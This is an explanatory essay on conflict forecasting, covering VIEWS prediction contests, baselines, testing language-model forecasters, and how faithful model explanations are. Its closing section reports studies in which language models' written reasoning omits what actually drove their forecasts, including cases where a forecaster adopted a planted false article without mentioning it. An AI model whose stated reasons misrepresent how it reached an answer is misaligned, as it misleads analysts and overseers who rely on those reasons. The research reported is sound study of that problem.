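Simple baselines are hard to beat in conflict forecasting. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes an earlier VIEWS contest in which 15 teams forecast changes in state-based violence, including changes in months that were still in the future (October 2020 to March 2021). A rule that always predicted "no change" beat most of the models on common measures. The models had still learned something, since a combination of all of them did significantly better than the average single entry, according to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*.

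For the second contest, the 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge, 13 teams submitted probability distributions of monthly deaths in state-based conflict for countries worldwide, grid squares in Africa and the Middle East, or both. They forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only data up to October of the year before, and July 2024 to June 2025 using data up to April 2024. PRIO (2024) published the forecasts on a public dashboard as the 2024–25 period began, so nobody could adjust them afterwards.

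The organisers scored several baselines over the six earlier years:

| Baseline | What it forecasts | Average CRPS, countries | Average CRPS, grid squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| Last value | The latest known month repeats, with some random variation | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Conflictology | Each of the last 12 months is equally likely to repeat | 49.36 | 0.51 |
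| Conflictology with neighbours | The same, with the surrounding squares added | – | 0.45 |
| Twenty-year draw | Random months from the past 20 years | 56.17 | 0.45 |

The "last value" baseline closely resembles the "no change" rule that did so well in the earlier contest, but here it came last. Its poor result came mostly from 2023, when it scored 679 for countries, against 54 for a forecast of all zeros. It had projected the deaths of October 2022 across the whole year, but that was a very bloody month in Ethiopia's Tigray war, and a truce followed in November. The earlier contest, unlike this one, measured deaths on a logarithmic scale, which shrinks errors of this kind. A simple rule can therefore do very well or very badly depending on the year and the scoring method, and a model that beats one baseline may still lose to another.

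A little over halfway through the July 2024 to June 2025 period, Conflictology, which an official could compute in a spreadsheet, was leading for both countries and grid squares, according to PRIO's standings from February 2025. For countries, two models came closest: one by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius that tracks how countries move between states of conflict, and a Bayesian statistical model by Patrick Brandt.

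By the end of the period, the models of Mittermaier and colleagues ranked first among all the entries for grid squares, though that ranking may not include baselines such as Conflictology. Their method uses one model to estimate the chance that anyone will die in a square in a given month, and a second to estimate how many would die if someone did. The program then builds a sample of 1,000 possible death tolls, in which the share of non-zero tolls matches the estimated chance of any deaths.

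Over the six earlier years, the team's best models beat the best baseline by a small margin, an average of 0.007 on the CRPS. In 2018, for example, one of them scored 0.130, while a forecast of all zeros scored 0.144. To interpret such differences, Mittermaier and colleagues created artificial data with the same share of zeros and deliberately spoiled good forecasts. Each 10 per cent of violent cases they spoiled raised the score by 0.018 to 0.027, so a difference of 0.007 is equivalent to spoiling about 3 or 4 per cent of them. The team takes this as evidence that the improvement is real and not chance variation, but the experiment only shows how large the improvement is. The models' lead over nearly every baseline in all six years is better evidence that it is real.

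Mittermaier and colleagues also ranked their main model and five baselines country by country. Across all countries, the model came fifth out of six on the CRPS. About half of the countries saw no violence, and there the model scored worse than the baselines because it always allows a small chance of deaths. When the team kept only the countries and years with violence, the model came first. As they argue, these cases matter most to users, but selecting them also favours any model that leans towards predicting violence, because it removes the peaceful cases where false alarms would worsen that model's score.

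### The hard problem

A fairer way to test early warning is to select cases by what forecasters knew at the time. A test might include every country that had been peaceful for the previous two years, whether or not violence followed. False alarms would then count in full, and the wars in Ukraine and Ethiopia would no longer dominate the score. Such a test would show whether a system has any skill at predicting the onset of violence, which a worldwide average can easily hide.

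The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call forecasting for prevention a "hard problem". Recent violence is by far the best predictor of future violence, but a country on the verge of its first war has no recent violence to base a forecast on. Income, political institutions and similar conditions can help identify countries at risk, but they hardly change from month to month, so they do not help predict when fighting will start. There are also few past onsets to learn from. Current systems are therefore much better at finding dangerous places than at predicting when violence will erupt there, according to Mittermaier and colleagues, who cite Mueller and Rauh among others.

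Their own model has the same weakness. In one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99 per cent of the values in its forecast sample for 2018 were zero deaths, but significant violence followed. The teams in the earlier VIEWS contest also had trouble predicting outbreaks in previously peaceful places. Mueller and Rauh's ConflictForecast uses news to find earlier signs of conflict, and its model for the 2023/24 challenge used 15 news topics.

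A probability distribution helps to some extent. Tension can last for years without open fighting, so in a peaceful country the most likely value is nearly always zero. A distribution can still peak at zero while showing that the chance of a major war has risen from 1 to 4 per cent. The official can act on that increase, although it will take a great many such forecasts to establish whether the 4 per cent was right.

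### When the answer leaks into the test

Language models are an obvious candidate for the hard problem because they can process reports of tensions before anyone has died. But testing them on past events may overstate their accuracy. If a researcher asks a model today whether a ceasefire signed last March survived until June, the answer may already be in its training data.

The usual precaution is to ask only about events after the model's "knowledge cutoff", the date when its training text ends. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is not enough. Cutoff dates are estimates, later rounds of training can add newer information, and developers have a financial incentive to make their models look accurate. A model that searches the web may also find the outcome, because a search engine may return an article with the wrong date or a page updated after the event.

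Telling the model to ignore what it has learned does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, cites an experiment in which this instruction left a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores. The review also examines claims that AI had matched or beaten human forecasters on past questions. In one test of 177 questions, the AI system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. But the researchers had applied a statistical correction only to the AI forecasts, and without it the system scored 0.0999. The result also did not hold on a different set of questions.

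Live questions avoid the leak because their answers do not exist yet. ForecastBench, the ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasters, releases 1,000 questions every two weeks and scores the forecasts as events unfold. Scoring can take years, since some of the questions are about events ten years away. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions settled so far are mostly short-term.

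### Language models against expert forecasters

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model on ForecastBench and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that the two would draw level in late 2026. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably done so.

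Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores still date from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the age of the scores is a real weakness. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none of those with enough settled market questions had clearly beaten that price. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster. A forecaster could therefore score near the top on those questions by copying the market price.

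The Metaculus contests avoid both objections, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions during the same season, and the AI systems cannot see the experts' forecasts. Ten professional forecasters compete as a team against the ten best AI systems, and a negative score means that the AI team did worse. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in that round.

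None of these results establishes how well language models forecast war. The spring round had 99 shared questions in up to 17 subject areas, including geopolitics, but Metaculus gives no separate score for any subject, and a score based on about six questions would mean little anyway. ForecastBench draws on ACLED's conflict data, but its typical questions are about whether a count will rise by some percentage, such as whether Niger will have at least 10 per cent more protests than this month. That is closer to predicting the course of existing unrest than to predicting a new war. The best available evidence on politics is the opinion of de Neufville, who in 2025 had doubts about AI systems on social and political questions in particular, but now considers them close to the best humans. A direct test would ask language models, statistical systems and human experts the onset question every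 month, for the same peaceful countries, and score all three against Conflictology.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

All of these scores assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome, but governments pay for early warning in order to change the outcome. If a ministry reads a 60 per cent warning and sends mediators, and the fighting never starts, the warning counts as a false alarm with a Brier score of 0.36. A 5 per cent forecast would have scored better for the same outcome, at 0.0025, but the ministry might not have sent mediators in response to it.

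The effect can also distort calibration. Suppose a system issues 100 warnings, each giving a 20 per cent chance of an outbreak, and 20 outbreaks would follow if nobody acted. Officials act on half of the warnings and halve the risk in those cases. Only 15 outbreaks follow, so a system that estimated the original risk correctly appears to have exaggerated it. If its builders then retrain it on those outcomes, it will learn to associate the same danger signs with fewer outbreaks and will give lower probabilities next time. Officials may then relax when they need to act.

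The distortion is probably small for public systems at present, since officials often fail to respond to warnings. It is hard to be sure because the VIEWS team seldom learns what governments do with its forecasts. An agency could also use the argument as an excuse, by describing every false alarm as a war it had prevented, and nobody could contradict it without a record of what the agency did.

If an agency logged who received each warning and what they did about it, evaluators could score the ignored warnings separately. But officials presumably act on the warnings they find most convincing, so the ignored ones would not be a representative sample of all warnings.

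Another approach is to ask for two forecasts, one of the risk if the ministry sends mediators and one of the risk if it does not. Only one of them can be scored, because the ministry will take only one of these options. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts of this kind among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do.

Random assignment would give the clearest answer. When there are more credible warnings than mediators, a government could choose among similar cases by lot and compare what happened, but few ministers would want to defend that politically. A fixed threshold would be less controversial. If the FAO's planned fund releases money whenever its conflict index crosses a set level, places just above that level will get help and places just below it will not, although their risks are almost the same. Less violence afterwards in the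 places that got help would be evidence that the help worked. Evaluators could also use the places just below the threshold to check how accurate the forecasts were when the fund did not intervene. They would need many such cases, which would probably take many years to collect.

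## Interpretability: readable models and explanations added afterwards

An official can know that a forecasting system has scored well without knowing why this month's forecast rose from 4 to 20 per cent. If the model is simple enough, an analyst can find the reason by reading the model itself. If it is too complex, the analyst needs a second method that probes the finished model and estimates what drove the forecast. This estimate, called a post-hoc explanation, can be wrong because it is separate from the calculation that produced the forecast.

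Some systems already give users explanations. *The geometry of conflict* notes that ACLED's CAST has a feature headed "What's driving the forecasts?" and that ConflictForecast shows which news topics raise or lower a country's risk.

### A model that fits on a page

Logistic regression is the readable model that conflict researchers know best. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

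log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of violence, p / (1 − p) is the odds, the x's are the features, and the b's are weights the model learns in training. Because the weights add up on a logarithmic scale, each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed amount.

The odds in the Africa desk's warning rose sixfold, from 1 to 24 (4 per cent) to 1 to 4 (20 per cent). Suppose the weight for a recent coup attempt is 0.69, which doubles the odds, and the weight for fighting in a neighbouring country is 1.10, which triples them. If both happened last month, they account for the whole rise. An analyst can check this by hand and work out that the figure would fall to 11 per cent if the report of a coup attempt proved false.

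Short models of this kind have a respectable record. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a model with few variables and a simple specification. It distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable two years ahead, with over 80 per cent accuracy. The same model worked for both civil wars and nonviolent democratic collapses.

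A longer one is in regular use. According to the Early Warning Project's *Methodology*, the project estimates the risk of a new mass killing within two years in more than 160 countries. Until 2016 it averaged three models, one of them a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. In 2017 it switched to a single logistic regression with over 30 variables and an "elastic-net" penalty, which shrinks the weights and can set weak ones to zero. The team chose this model because its accuracy compared well with the alternatives, including an average of several models, and because people could interpret it fairly easily. Anyone can look up the weights online. About two in three of the countries that later had a new mass killing had ranked among the top 30 that year. (Whether readable models usually cost accuracy is a separate argument.)

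A model with thirty weights is harder to read than one with three, because each weight describes the effect of one feature with all the others held fixed, and the features tend to move together. Countries with high infant mortality also tend to be poor and badly governed, so a small weight on infant mortality may only mean that another feature already carries the same information. A plain logistic model also gives a coup attempt the same effect on the odds everywhere, unless its builders add a term for a specific combination, such as a coup attempt and unpaid soldiers. An additive model relaxes a different restriction, that each feature has a fixed weight, by replacing the weight with a curve. An analyst could then see on a graph, for example, that the risk falls steeply in the first years after a war and then levels off.

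### Forecasting from precedents

A model can also be readable without weights. ShapeFinder, the pattern-matching model in *The geometry of conflict*, searches for past episodes that resemble the current one and forecasts that events will develop as they did then. Its only input is UCDP's record of conflict deaths in Africa and the Middle East since 1989.

The program adds up the past year's deaths in each grid square and groups squares with deaths into "active zones", joining those within about 100 km of each other. It discards isolated squares. Each zone becomes a three-dimensional pattern, with longitude, latitude and time as its axes. The program rescales every pattern to fit a cube of the same size, and the deaths to add up to one. This lets it compare a compact conflict with one that covered a larger area or unfolded more slowly.

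ShapeFinder uses the "earth mover's distance" to measure how alike two patterns are. If the deaths in each pattern were piles of soil, the distance would be the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other. The program tries each pattern in four orientations, because a war that spread from south-east to north-west may resemble one that spread from south-west to north-east. It also requires the two patterns to have similar numbers of active squares. It then collects what happened after each match and sorts these sequels into clusters of similar outcomes. Its forecast is the average of the largest cluster. If two of three sequels fall into one cluster, the program gives that scenario a probability of two-thirds.

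For the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023, the closest matches included episodes in Algeria, in Egypt and on the border between Mali and Niger. In each, killing was steady in one small area, and violence flared briefly around it. The largest cluster contained ten sequels. The forecast correctly placed most of the deaths in two squares near the coast but underestimated a second group of deaths further south.

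An analyst who knows the region can argue with a forecast like this. They might object that the Malian episode involved different armed groups and terrain, or that the rescaling allows a conflict with 50 deaths to match one with 5,000. The program used these precedents to make the forecast, rather than their being an explanation added afterwards. They also carry some information, since the study found that more similar patterns tended to have more similar sequels.

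Readability has limits here too. According to the study itself, people struggle to judge three-dimensional shapes, especially on a flat page, so an analyst may be unable to see why the program matched two episodes. The analyst can still see where and when the precedents took place. About 10 per cent of later deaths occurred outside the active zones, where the model cannot forecast violence. Its error was lower than that of VIEWS in over 62 per cent of the grid squares compared, mostly by small margins. However, the comparison covered forecasts only up to six months ahead, while VIEWS had tuned its model for forecasts up to 36 months ahead.

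### Dividing the credit

Nobody can read a random forest with hundreds of trees in this way, and an ensemble such as VIEWS is even harder to read. The most widely used explanation for such models is the SHAP value, the share of a single prediction credited to one feature. It is based on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

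Suppose a model has only two features, conflict history and governance, and gives these risks for one country:

| What the model knows | Risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the country | 5% |
| Conflict history only | 30% |
| Governance only | 10% |
| Both | 40% |

Together the features raise the risk by 35 points. How much of that belongs to history depends on the order in which the model receives the information. History adds 25 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after governance. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order:

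φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula φᵢ is the credit for feature i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the forecast when the model knows only the features in the set S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always one half:

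- History: ½ × (30 − 5) + ½ × (40 − 10) = 27.5 points
- Governance: ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (40 − 30) = 7.5 points

The credits add up to the full 35 points, which is one of the formula's attractions. But governance adds 5 points on its own and 10 in a country with a violent history. An official might want to know that the two features reinforce each other, and the single figure of 7.5 for governance does not show this.

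A model cannot usually run with an input left blank, so the software has to fill in the features it is treating as unknown. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which takes values from a "background" set of other cases and averages the resulting forecasts. The choice of background determines what the SHAP values explain. With a background of all countries, they explain why this country is riskier than average. The Africa desk wants to know why the risk has risen since last month, so the background should be the same country's values from last month.

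The number of possible sets also grows very fast. With 30 features, an exact calculation involves more than 500 million sets for each feature. General-purpose software therefore uses samples, and two runs can give different answers. Hwang and colleagues explained the same predictions of the same models five times, drawing a new background of 100 cases each time. On a large set of loan data, with a neural network, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 per cent of the comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, it stayed the same about 96 to 97 per cent of the time. Faster exact methods exist for models made of decision trees, so a team that uses a random forest can avoid most of this noise by keeping the background fixed.

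For neural networks there is an alternative called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline, such as a country with average values for everything, and moves all the inputs in small steps towards the values of the country in question. At each step it measures how strongly the forecast responds to each input, and it then adds up the responses:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

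F is the model, x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. As with SHAP, the credits add up to the difference between the actual forecast and the forecast for the baseline.

In *Integrating XAI for Predictive Conflict Analytics*, Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues applied the method to a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Some of them had developed this transformer with the Italian foreign ministry. It uses 48 weeks of ACLED event counts to forecast deaths over the next 12 weeks in 168 countries. The team used average values as the baseline because a week without clashes may be informative, and with a baseline of zero the method would have given no credit to the absence of events.

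Some types of event mattered consistently across countries. Recent weeks mattered only slightly more than earlier ones, and Macis and colleagues report on their poster that "no clear temporal pattern emerges". This is surprising, because recent violence is usually the best predictor of future violence. The network may have found a different way to forecast, it may have learned poorly, or the attributions may be misleading. The study's results don't show which explanation is right, because it was not designed to compare the network's accuracy with that of other models and it reports no test of the attributions.

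### Farmers, herders and the local council

Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, used SHAP values to weigh two explanations for communal violence in West Africa, such as the clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria. The violence may result from competition for land and water, from weak or unfair institutions, or from both.

They divided the region into half-degree grid squares, the size that VIEWS uses, and forecast whether communal violence would occur in each square in each three-month period. They trained random forests on data from 2012 to 2019 and tested them on 2020. The record of violence came from ACLED, which captured far more of it in central and north-eastern Nigeria than UCDP did. The features fell into four groups:

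- **Base:** population density and night-time lights, a rough measure of local wealth. Every version of the model included these.
- **Environment:** rainfall, temperature, soil moisture, vegetation, farm production, land cover and food insecurity.
- **Governance:** national institutions, ethnic groups, remoteness, and surveys of trust in local government and traditional leaders.
- **Conflict:** current and past violence in the square and around it.

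Mittermaier and Gottwick scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.06, because violence occurred in about 6 per cent of squares in each test period.

Without conflict history, adding either environment or governance features to the base features improved the score, and environment helped more. Once the model had conflict history, neither made any real difference. Retraining the model with a different random seed often changed the score more than adding or removing a group of features did.

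The SHAP values gave a different ranking, with governance affecting the full model's forecasts significantly more than environment did. Trust in local government and in traditional leaders had the largest individual effects among the governance features in early 2020, and the share of farmland lost over the previous five years had the largest among the environmental ones. An adviser would therefore have told the ministry to worry about the environment or about governance depending on whether they used the restricted models or the SHAP values.

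Mittermaier and Gottwick prefer the SHAP ranking because a model that ignores past conflict is a poor picture of the real world. They argue that bad governance and lost farmland have already affected the conflict record, so adding them to the model mostly shifts importance from past violence to its underlying causes. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. A SHAP value measures how much a feature changes the forecasts, and a feature can change them a lot without making them more accurate. Here, a model without the governance features did just as well. Mittermaier and Gottwick say that such findings hold only within the model's representation of the world, and that analysts should check its warnings against qualitative evidence.

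They also suggest that a broader model might detect warning signs in places with no history of violence. That would be a much better reason to include governance. To test it, they would have to score the previously peaceful squares separately.

### What the credit leaves out

SHAP values and similar measures do not identify causes. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* tested the sensitivity of its forecasts by raising each selected feature by 10 per cent and recording the change. The strongest response came from life expectancy for Ukraine, and from the efficiency of industrial water use for Mexico and Rwanda. This does not show that using water more efficiently in industry would affect the Mexican drug war. The feature may happen to track the killing over time, or distinguish Mexico from other countries. The paper itself distinguishes predictive relevance from causation.

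DynAttn also shows that a single system can be readable in one part and need post-hoc explanations in another. The model scales each feature up or down by a number called a "gate". If the gate is zero, an analyst can be sure that the feature had no effect. The remaining features enter a neural network, and the developers had to run tests from outside to learn what happens to them there.

Correlated features cause a different problem for explanations. A conflict model might include deaths last month, deaths over the past three months and deaths in neighbouring squares, which mostly rise and fall together. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied models that build decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the first tree happens to use deaths last month, it removes part of the signal that the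 features share. The remaining signal slightly favours the same feature in the next tree, and over thousands of trees most of the credit can go to a feature that was used first almost by accident. With a different random seed, another feature might have received the credit, even though the forecasts would be practically the same.

The damage varies a great deal between datasets. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 between related features, the usual procedure of explaining the best single model scored 0.958 for the consistency of its feature rankings across repeated runs. One very large model scored 0.938, while averaging the SHAP values of independently trained models raised the score to about 0.98. On real breast-cancer data, averaging raised it from 0.376 to 0.925. A ministry that averages explanations in this way should also issue the average forecast of the same models, because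 otherwise the explanation would describe the whole group and the forecast would come from only one model. Mittermaier and Gottwick instead add up the SHAP values for a whole group of related features. This takes less computation and suits an official who does not need to know whether the model relied more on last month's deaths or last quarter's.

Even without such duplicates, equally accurate models can rely on different features. Statisticians call a collection of models with nearly the same accuracy a "Rashomon set". *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) examined such sets on 28 datasets, using AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train many models automatically. The most important features were largely the same across AutoGluon's near-best models but often differed across H2O's.

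This lets an agency choose a model because it prefers the explanation, a practice known as "x-hacking". A government that wanted to blame drought rather than an ally's misrule could train fifty models, discard the inaccurate ones, and publish the forecast whose explanation ranked rainfall highest, without falsifying any number. To prevent this, the agency would have to choose its model on accuracy alone before anyone computed an explanation, and keep a record of the models it rejected.

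### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved for a given input. This does not require the model to be good, and an explanation can be sensible without being faithful.

Checking that the credits add up to the total is a weak test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to make the credits match the total pass it automatically. In the two-feature example, the wrong split of 7.5 points to history and 27.5 to governance would also add up to 35.

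A better test is to remove the features that the explanation calls important and see what happens to the forecast. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out two common versions:

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the named features)

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(everything except the named features)

Here f(x) is the original forecast. Sufficiency is close to zero when the named features are enough to reproduce the forecast, and comprehensiveness is large when the forecast depends on them.

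The two can disagree about the same explanations. For example, a model might give a 40 per cent forecast based on three features: deaths last month, deaths over the past three months, and a recent coup attempt. One explanation includes only last month's deaths, and another includes only the coup attempt.

| Explanation | Forecast with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Forecast without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
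|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths last month | 30% | 10 | 38% | 2 |
| Coup attempt | 12% | 28 | 30% | 10 |

Last month's death count scores well on sufficiency because it reproduces most of the forecast by itself, but it scores poorly on comprehensiveness because the model can use the three-month total when that count is missing. Conflict models have many such near-duplicate inputs, so the two measures probably often disagree.

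A third test, "infidelity", changes the inputs many times at random and compares each change in the forecast with the change that the explanation predicts:

Infidelity = average of [ φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

I is the change to the inputs, and φ·I is the predicted effect, found by multiplying each feature's credit by its change and adding the results. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that evaluators must justify their choice of test by the explanation's intended use. For example, an official who asks whether the warning would still hold if the border reports were false needs comprehensiveness, while one who has room for a single reason in a briefing, and wants it to be enough to support the figure, needs sufficiency.

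Published results from removal tests are encouraging but modest. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested a sales-forecasting model by hiding its inputs in order of the importance the explanation assigned them. Across 30 series drawn at random from about 175,000, the forecasts got worse much faster than when the inputs were hidden in random order. The explanation was therefore not worthless, but a random order is a weak baseline.

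DynAttn's developers tested a conflict model by setting one feature's gate to zero at a time. For Rwanda, removing any of several measures of past violence, or the rate of stunted growth among children, raised the squared error by more than 40 per cent. This test measures how much the model's accuracy depended on each feature, whereas a faithfulness test would measure how much the forecast itself changed, whether or not it was right.

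Removing inputs can also create cases that could never exist, such as a country with 500 deaths last month and none in the past three months. The training data contains nothing like this, so the model's output may reveal little about how it treats real countries. For this reason, *H-Sets* (2026), a study of image recognition, used a method that fills in the missing parts with plausible values. Another solution is to retrain the model without the feature, which takes a lot of computation for large neural networks but little for a random forest. Mittermaier and Gottwick in effect did this with whole groups of features. But retraining produces a new model, which can learn to use other features that carry similar information, so the result shows whether the information was replaceable, not whether the original model used it.

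Another kind of test replaces the numbers a model has learned with random ones and produces the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it did not reflect what the model had learned. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) applied a version of this test to 100 images and measured how closely the feature rankings matched before and after randomisation. A random forest has no such numbers to randomise, but a team could shuffle the record of which squares had violence, retrain the forest and compare the explanations.

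Explanation methods can also disagree about the same forecast. A common alternative to SHAP is LIME, which fits a small linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes two methods applied to a neural network's prediction of diabetes. Both ranked glucose first, but only SHAP counted the patient's body-mass index as evidence against diabetes. At least one of the explanations would have misled a doctor who wanted to know how body-mass index affected the prediction.

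Agreement between explanations does not prove that they are correct. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP explanations of equally good models differed on the most important feature in 10 to 12 per cent of cases, while LIME explanations almost never differed. The study suggests that LIME's simple approximations tend to pick the same dominant feature for every model, which would hide real differences. Neither method was entirely right about which way forecasts moved when the inputs changed. Caraker and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and others that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

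Of these results, only DynAttn's come from a conflict model. Mittermaier and Gottwick, like Macis and colleagues, report attributions without testing whether they are faithful. These tests are not difficult to run, and a ministry buying a forecasting system could ask for them.

### "There was violence last month"

Suppose a system gives a country a 60 per cent chance of at least 25 battle deaths next month, and its only explanation is that there was violence last month. That explanation may be faithful, since a model with a single feature could have produced the forecast, and an analyst could check it in a minute. The official who receives it may still find it unsatisfying, because they already knew about last month's violence from the news.

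Knowing that a forecast rests on recent fighting helps an official decide how much weight to give it. An official who has already raised their own estimate because of the fighting can avoid counting it twice. If the reports of fighting turn out to be false, the warning no longer has a basis. The official can also see what the model has not considered. A forecast for Ethiopia based on the deaths of October 2022 would have had the same explanation, and anyone who knew about the truce that followed in November could have discounted it.

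A longer explanation would probably be more welcome. Mittermaier and Gottwick's full model could tell the official about distrust of the local council and lost farmland as well as past violence. That account might be faithful too, since the full model does use those features. But its forecasts were no better than those of a model that knew only the base features and the history of conflict, so an official who trusted it more because it sounded wiser would be making a mistake. (Experiments on users can show how often people make it.)

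The short explanation would satisfy most of the official texts. It is "appropriately understandable", as NATO asks, and explainable in NIST's sense. It does less well on what NIST calls interpretability, because it gives the official no indication of who is fighting or what might stop them. An agency that wants more has to specify what the reader should be able to do with an explanation, such as name the report that, if false, would cancel the warning.

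The explanation would not apply to the Africa desk's country, which had been at peace for three years. Something else must have raised the figure from 4 to 20 per cent, perhaps a coup attempt, a change in the news or a quirk in the data, and the official has good reason to ask which. A language model could give a detailed answer, with the names of the commanders and the terms of the broken agreement, but someone would still have to test whether those reasons had produced the figure.

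## Written reasons from language models and their effect on analysts

A language model can give several paragraphs of reasons with its forecast. For the Africa desk's country, it might write that unpaid soldiers have abandoned two border posts, that the opposition has rejected the election date, and that similar standoffs in the region have turned violent about one time in five. An official can follow this without training in statistics, which makes it more attractive than a list of SHAP values. But the model generates this text just as it generates the 20 per cent forecast, and the text may not describe what produced that number.

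### Two routes from the news to the number

Many language models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. A model produces text in small pieces, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the question, any news articles supplied with it and the reasoning so far. When the model writes a forecast such as "20 per cent", it can draw on its reasoning or directly on the articles. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the second route as a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning. If the model takes it, the reasoning may agree with the answer without having contributed to it. For example, a general's threat in one of the articles could raise the forecast by ten percentage points while the written reasons are mostly about a failed harvest.

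Nobody can tell how a model reached its answer just by reading its written reasons, so researchers change something and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If a serious mistake in the middle of the reasoning does not change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on that part.

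*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes another common test, in which researchers give a model a hint. They first ask it a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they pick one of the other options at random, say C, and ask again, this time starting with the claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model does not switch to C, they set the case aside. If it does, the hint very probably caused the change, and the usual scoring counts the model's explanation as faithful only if it mentions the professor.

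The same paper disputes that scoring, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might have led the model to look at C again and find a good argument for it, and that argument would then be a real part of how it reached the answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning, so searching for the word "professor" can wrongly classify reasoning as either faithful or unfaithful. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the result also depends on which classifier decides whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

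*Lie to Me* also cites a comparison in which three "reasoning models", which developers train to write long chains of thought, were substantially more faithful than ordinary language models. The comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions, so its result may not apply to forecasting. An evaluator can check a mathematical argument for logical errors, but a forecast has no single correct line of reasoning to check against, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) points out. When that study told models to ignore what they already knew, the reasoning models' forecasts differed most from forecasts made without that knowledge, although their written reasoning looked the cleanest. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that these models followed the instruction best.

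### Taking one article away

The most direct evidence on forecasting comes from Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They tested Eternis-Forecaster, a language model trained to answer questions about future events from a handful of news articles. (Some of them work for Eternis, which makes the model, and others for Goodfire, which develops tools for examining models from the inside.)

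For 354 questions, they deleted one article at a time and ran the model three times on each version. They then compared the average probability and the wording of the reasons with those from the full set of articles. Of 1,303 deletions, 460 changed the average probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 cases (23 per cent), the wording changed no more than it normally does between two runs on identical articles, so a reader could not have told from the text that the missing article mattered.

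The true share could be higher or lower. Each average comes from only three runs, so some of the five-point shifts may be chance, in which case there was no real change for the reasoning to reflect. The comparison of wording counted shared words and character sequences, so it could also have missed a small but decisive change, such as a single "not". On the other hand, reasoning can change in wording and still be inaccurate, so the other 77 per cent of cases were not necessarily faithful.

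The team also ran a forecasting version of the hint test. For each of 489 questions, it added one misleading article written by another language model:

| What the forecaster did with the false article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Adopted it and mentioned it | 81.2% |
| Adopted it without mentioning it | 2.5% |
| Mentioned it but resisted it | 14.7% |

False articles easily swayed the model's forecasts, but its written reasons usually disclosed their influence. Sarfati and colleagues caution against comparing the 2.5 per cent directly with the 23 per cent, because they calculated the two rates on different bases. The contrast is still plausible, since a striking false article gives the model something obvious to write about, whereas a genuine article may overlap with four others and shift the forecast less noticeably.

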